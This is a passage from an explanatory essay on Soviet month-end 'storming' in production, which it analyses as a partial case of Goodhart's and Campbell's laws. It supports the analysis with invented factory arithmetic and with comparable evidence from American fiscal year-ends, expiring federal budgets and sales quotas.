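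Monthly deadlines also made reserves less useful. Suppliers rushed to meet them too, so materials arrived mostly at the end of the month, and by the middle of the next one a factory might have only half the stock its accounts recorded. Because factories shared the same deadlines, their stocks rose and fell together, whereas different deadlines would have cancelled out some of these swings across industry. This complicates Bródy's own evidence that stocks hardly changed after 1949, since the accounts recorded them only at the turn of the month. Usable reserves could have shrunk without changing the recorded totals, although on Bródy's account the rush would have caused this. He did not estimate the cost to the economy, but concluded that personal rewards should depend on something other than the periodic plan.

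Storming also occurred in work that needed no steel or parts, where late deliveries can hardly explain it. Lskavyan (2022), in *Storming in agent recruitment*, used declassified files from 1961 to 1990 to study how the KGB, the Soviet security service, recruited agents in Latvia. Recruitment surged in the middle and at the end of the year, when the required reporting periods ended. The surges were more likely in strategically less important areas and among less educated recruits.

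## Storming as an example of Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

Storming was known years before Goodhart's law (1975) and Campbell's law (1976). Patolichev complained about it in 1941, Bródy measured it in 1956, and Berliner and Nove had both published their accounts by 1958. At most, we can use the laws to group storming with a wider class of failures, and it fits that class only in part.

### What the two laws say

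Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England, was writing about monetary policy. British officials had hoped to control the growth of the money supply through a relationship, seen in past data, between the money people held, their incomes and interest rates. The relationship broke down when they tried to use it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives Goodhart's original wording: any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing in 1997 about the auditing of British universities.

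The American psychologist Donald Campbell was concerned with how governments evaluate social programmes. He proposed that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He made this claim "at least for the U.S. scene" and called the evidence mostly anecdotal. In Texarkana, for example, schools paid outside contractors according to how much their pupils' test scores rose, and the contractors taught the answers to questions that would be on the final test. The scores were then little guide to what the pupils knew, and the teaching suffered.

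Goodhart's wording covers only the loss of information, while Campbell's covers damage to the activity itself. A statistical relationship can collapse without misconduct or harm, for example because bank customers change their habits for ordinary reasons. Both effects occurred in Texarkana, but one can occur without the other.

### Nails and month-ends

Campbell thought the problem might be universal, and cited as evidence Berliner's book and an earlier study by David Granick on the harm done by Soviet production goals. Campbell's examples from this literature were about what factories made. Factories with a target in roubles stuck to one product to avoid retooling, and nail factories made whatever size of nail suited the target. Campbell did not include storming, although Berliner had described it. The closest example was American police forces, which could raise the share of crimes they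 solved by not recording a complaint until they had solved it. Unlike storming, this changes only when a complaint is recorded, not when the work is done.

Campbell also cited V. F. Ridgway's 1956 article *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements*, which appeared in *Administrative Science Quarterly* one issue after an article by Berliner on Soviet managers. According to an online guide to Ridgway's article, he drew on writing about Soviet planning and reported that Soviet investigators had decided by 1940 that no single measure of a firm's success was adequate.

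In *Dysfunctional consequences of performance measurements*, Martin summarises several of Ridgway's cases that involve the end of the month. Investigators in a law enforcement agency had to complete eight cases a month, and towards the end of the month they picked quick ones and left more urgent ones waiting. Factory managers with a production quota likewise picked easy orders, regardless of which had arrived first. Others neglected repairs in order to set monthly production records. Martin does not mention storming or say which country the factories were in, but all three habits would have been familiar to Berliner's informants.

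Later writers on targets have mostly cited Soviet quotas in general rather than storming in particular. Smith (1995), in *On the unintended consequences of publishing performance data in the public sector*, draws on centrally planned economies in discussing British public services. Muller, in *The Tyranny of Metrics*, compares Soviet managers who met their targets with shoddy goods to schools that graduate pupils with minimal skills and police who record serious thefts as minor ones. An online essay, *The Importance of Goodhart's Law*, calls the Soviet nail factory the most famous example of the law.

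Chancellor, in *Performance indicators are most successful when they originate from professionals*, calls the story of the nail factory an urban legend with a large grain of truth. Storming is better documented, with output figures from Hungary and Lithuania, but it is a less straightforward example of Goodhart's or Campbell's law.

### What the totals could still show

Storming changes when a factory finishes its output, which products it makes and how well it makes them. These changes affect the totals differently.

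Moving output from one month to another barely changes a factory's total for the year. The invented tube factory in the previous section lost 200 tubes to a breakdown in January, then met its plan of 3,000 every month by borrowing 200 tubes from the next. At an even pace it would have finished 2,800 tubes in January, so its report overstated that month's work by about 7 per cent. Over the year it reported 36,000 tubes when an even pace would have given 35,800, a difference of less than 0.6 per cent. The borrowing could not grow indefinitely, because a factory can only finish what it has in progress.

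Strathern's wording therefore fits the monthly total much better than the annual one. A planner could still use the factory's reports to estimate roughly how many tubes the country had made in a year, even if the factory had stormed every month.

Goodhart's original wording fits a mistake officials made about capacity. Without a monthly deadline, a factory's output in its best ten days would be a reasonable guide to what it could produce. The deadline made factories save finishing work for the last ten days, so this peak output became a poor guide. Patolichev and the Hungarian statisticians still took it as a sign of idle capacity.

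Changes in products and quality do not cancel out in the same way. A good tractor made in January does not make up for a bad one made in December, and a customer who needed special steel sections gets no benefit from a surplus of ordinary ones. Bulganin's figures on rolled metal covered a full year, and the total still did not show the shortfalls. Output figures also leave out the harm to workers. *Trends in Soviet Industry* quotes L. K. Khotsyanov, a member of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, who linked workers' sick leave to storming, and especially to leaving most of the quota until the last third of the month. These effects are closer to Campbell's law than to Goodhart's.

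### Useless or harmful

El-Mhamdi and Hoang model a measure as the true goal plus an error, so choosing whatever scores highest on the measure means choosing partly for merit and partly for error. They call Goodhart's law weak when pushing the measure higher eventually does nothing for the goal, and strong when doing so harms the goal.

In their model, the outcome depends on how common very large errors are. If errors follow a normal distribution, in which extreme values are rare, the correlation between measure and goal among the top scores falls towards zero extremely slowly. If errors follow a power law and extreme values are more common in them than in the goal, this correlation turns negative.

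Borrowed output is an error of limited size, so on its own it would mainly make the monthly total less useful. But the model's main results also assume that the error is independent of the goal, and a storming manager creates the error by doing things that may damage the goal. Suppose that 3 per cent of the tubes the invented factory finishes in the last ten days of each month are scrap because of the rush, and that all its other tubes are sound:

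| Tubes over a year (invented) | Even pace | Storming |
|---|---|---|
| Reported as finished | 35,800 | 36,000 |
| Scrap caused by the rush | 0 | 432 |
| Usable | 35,800 | 35,568 |

The factory reports 200 more tubes but delivers 232 fewer usable ones. Austin (1996), in *Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations*, calls this kind of result dysfunction, because the arrangement produces the opposite of what the organisation wanted. If the same rush had produced no scrap, it would have done customers almost no harm, though it might still have harmed the workers. How much storming harmed customers therefore depends on defect rates within the month, which are missing from the Soviet evidence.

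### The date and the threshold

The usual explanation of storming depends on a deadline and a threshold, and neither Goodhart's law nor Campbell's law includes them. A nail factory with a target in tons has a reason to make heavy nails every day of the month, but it has a reason to rush on the thirtieth only if someone adds up the tons that night and pays a bonus for reaching a particular figure. By Berliner's account, a director who missed the monthly plan by one per cent could lose a bonus worth 20 to 50 per cent of basic salary. From the two laws alone, someone could have predicted that Soviet targets would distort something, but not that the distortion would recur at the end of each plan period.

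A threshold measured on a fixed date can also make producers slow down. Milk Producer (2009), a Canadian dairy magazine, describes quota rules under which a province that had produced too much might cut production drastically as the dairy year ended. The cut avoided a penalty but could leave the market short if demand was growing. The magazine presents the remedy as a continuous quota, which does not make provinces aim for a year-end threshold.

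MetalForming (2012), an American trade magazine, carried similar advice for factories. Its columnist describes metalworking companies where management accepted the month-end rush as normal and employees counted on the overtime. Companies paid extra for fast freight, made shipping mistakes and let quality slip. Based on experience as an adviser rather than a study, the columnist estimates that this could cut profits by 10 to 20 per cent. The columnist recommends managing by a three-month moving average so that companies no longer have to worry about the end of the month.

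If a factory brings forward 300 units from next month, its three-month average rises by only 100 units this month. Three months later, the average is 100 units lower than it would otherwise have been, because it still includes the depleted month but no longer includes the boosted one. Averaging makes borrowing from future output less rewarding, but a manager who needed those 100 units for a bonus would still have a reason to do it.

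### Deadlines without Soviet shortages

In the Soviet Union and Hungary, the effects of deadlines on the rush were hard to separate from those of shortages. American companies could usually buy the materials they needed, so a rush at the end of their accounting periods would suggest that deadlines can cause rushes without shortages.

The economist Paul Oyer looked for such a rush in *Fiscal Year Ends and Nonlinear Incentive Contracts*, published in 1998. Salespeople and executives often earn bonuses for reaching a yearly figure, which gives them a reason to hurry sales through before the financial year closes. Sales may also rise in December because of Christmas, so Oyer separated the two effects by comparing the quarterly sales of American manufacturers whose financial years ended in different months. Sales were higher in the last quarter of a company's financial year than in the middle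 quarters, and lower in the first. The swings were far smaller than those in Hungarian lorry output, although quarterly figures would hide a rush confined to the last few days.

Oyer's comparison is good evidence that the accounting calendar affects the timing of business even where supplies are reliable. It is weaker evidence about bonuses, because Oyer relied on how companies generally pay their staff rather than on each company's contracts. Companies also choose their own year-ends, perhaps with their sales pattern in mind. Because the study measures sales, it cannot show whether factories rushed their work or made worse goods.

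*Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, a 2017 paper by Jeffrey Liebman and Neale Mahoney, contains evidence on quality. US federal agencies generally lose any money they have not committed by 30 September, the end of the government's financial year. Using procurement records from 2004 to 2009, Liebman and Mahoney found that spending in the last week was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year and made up almost 9 per cent of the annual total.

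They then examined 686 major information technology projects, worth about $130 billion, which the government had rated on a public website. Projects that agencies began in the last week had between 2.2 and 5.6 times the odds of a lower rating, depending on the statistical method.

Haste is only one possible reason for the poor ratings. An agency may hold money back all year in case of an emergency, then spend what remains on projects it would not otherwise have funded. Those projects could have been poor choices even if the agency carried them out carefully. Congress also often approves budgets late, which can delay spending much as late parts delayed Soviet assembly shops.

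The Justice Department could carry over some unspent money for information technology. Its technology spending did not jump at the end of the year, and its year-end projects were not noticeably worse. It had the same calendar and Congress as the other agencies, so this suggests that expiring funds were the main cause of the spending jump and the worse projects elsewhere. However, Justice is only one department and may have differed in other ways. Federal agencies were also trying to use up a budget rather than reach an output target, so the study is more direct evidence of the general effect of a deadline than of what caused storming.

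Another American case suggests that quotas can reduce total sales as well as shift them between periods. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school magazine, reports a 2011 study by Harikesh Nair and Sanjog Misra of a Fortune 500 company that dropped its sales quotas. Revenue rose by 9 per cent, or about $1 million a month. If the quotas had only shifted sales between periods, dropping them should have left the total roughly unchanged. The quotas may also have discouraged salespeople who had already met them from trying to sell more. Other companies might not get the same result, particularly if their staff need more supervision.

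### The case for deadlines

A deadline can also help people coordinate. An assembly shop needs to know when its engines will arrive, and a farm needs to know whether its tractors will come before the harvest. Austin distinguishes measurement that managers use to motivate people from measurement they use for information, including scheduling. For example, a manager who knows how late a software project is can avoid bringing in people for the next stage too early. The same progress figure becomes motivational if it also determines which project manager gets the largest raise.

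Austin doubts that organisations can keep measurement for information separate from measurement for motivation, because people who know they are being measured want to look good. Management writers had compared performance measures to the instruments in an aeroplane cockpit. Austin suggests adding gremlins to the cockpit who work the controls, fear being replaced and decide what the instruments show. Similarly, Hungary's ten-day plans could have helped factories schedule their work, but became much less useful for this once bonuses depended on them.

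Some bunching is harmless. If a factory's goods leave on one ship at the end of the month, nobody gains much from having them ready on the tenth. A deadline may also prompt work that people would otherwise put off, in which case abolishing it would reduce the amount of work done instead of spreading it more evenly. Steady output throughout the month is therefore not always the right comparison.

Records of when a factory did its work, and how the work turned out, could distinguish harmless bunching from the harmful kind. If output falls after the deadline by as much as it rose before, the deadline has probably only moved work. If it falls by less, the deadline may have produced some extra work. The harm would appear in overtime, urgent freight, injuries, breakdowns and defects, provided that the factory recorded the day it made each faulty item, not just the day a customer returned it. The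 *MetalForming* columnist advises companies to check whether their quality and safety problems coincide with rushed production.

Even a clear match would not prove that the deadline was responsible, since late materials might arrive at the same time of the month. A ministry could have tested this by assigning similar factories different closing dates at random. If defects and overtime had moved to each factory's own closing date, the deadline would have been the likely cause. If they had stayed at the end of the calendar month, when suppliers made most of their deliveries, late materials would have been the better explanation.
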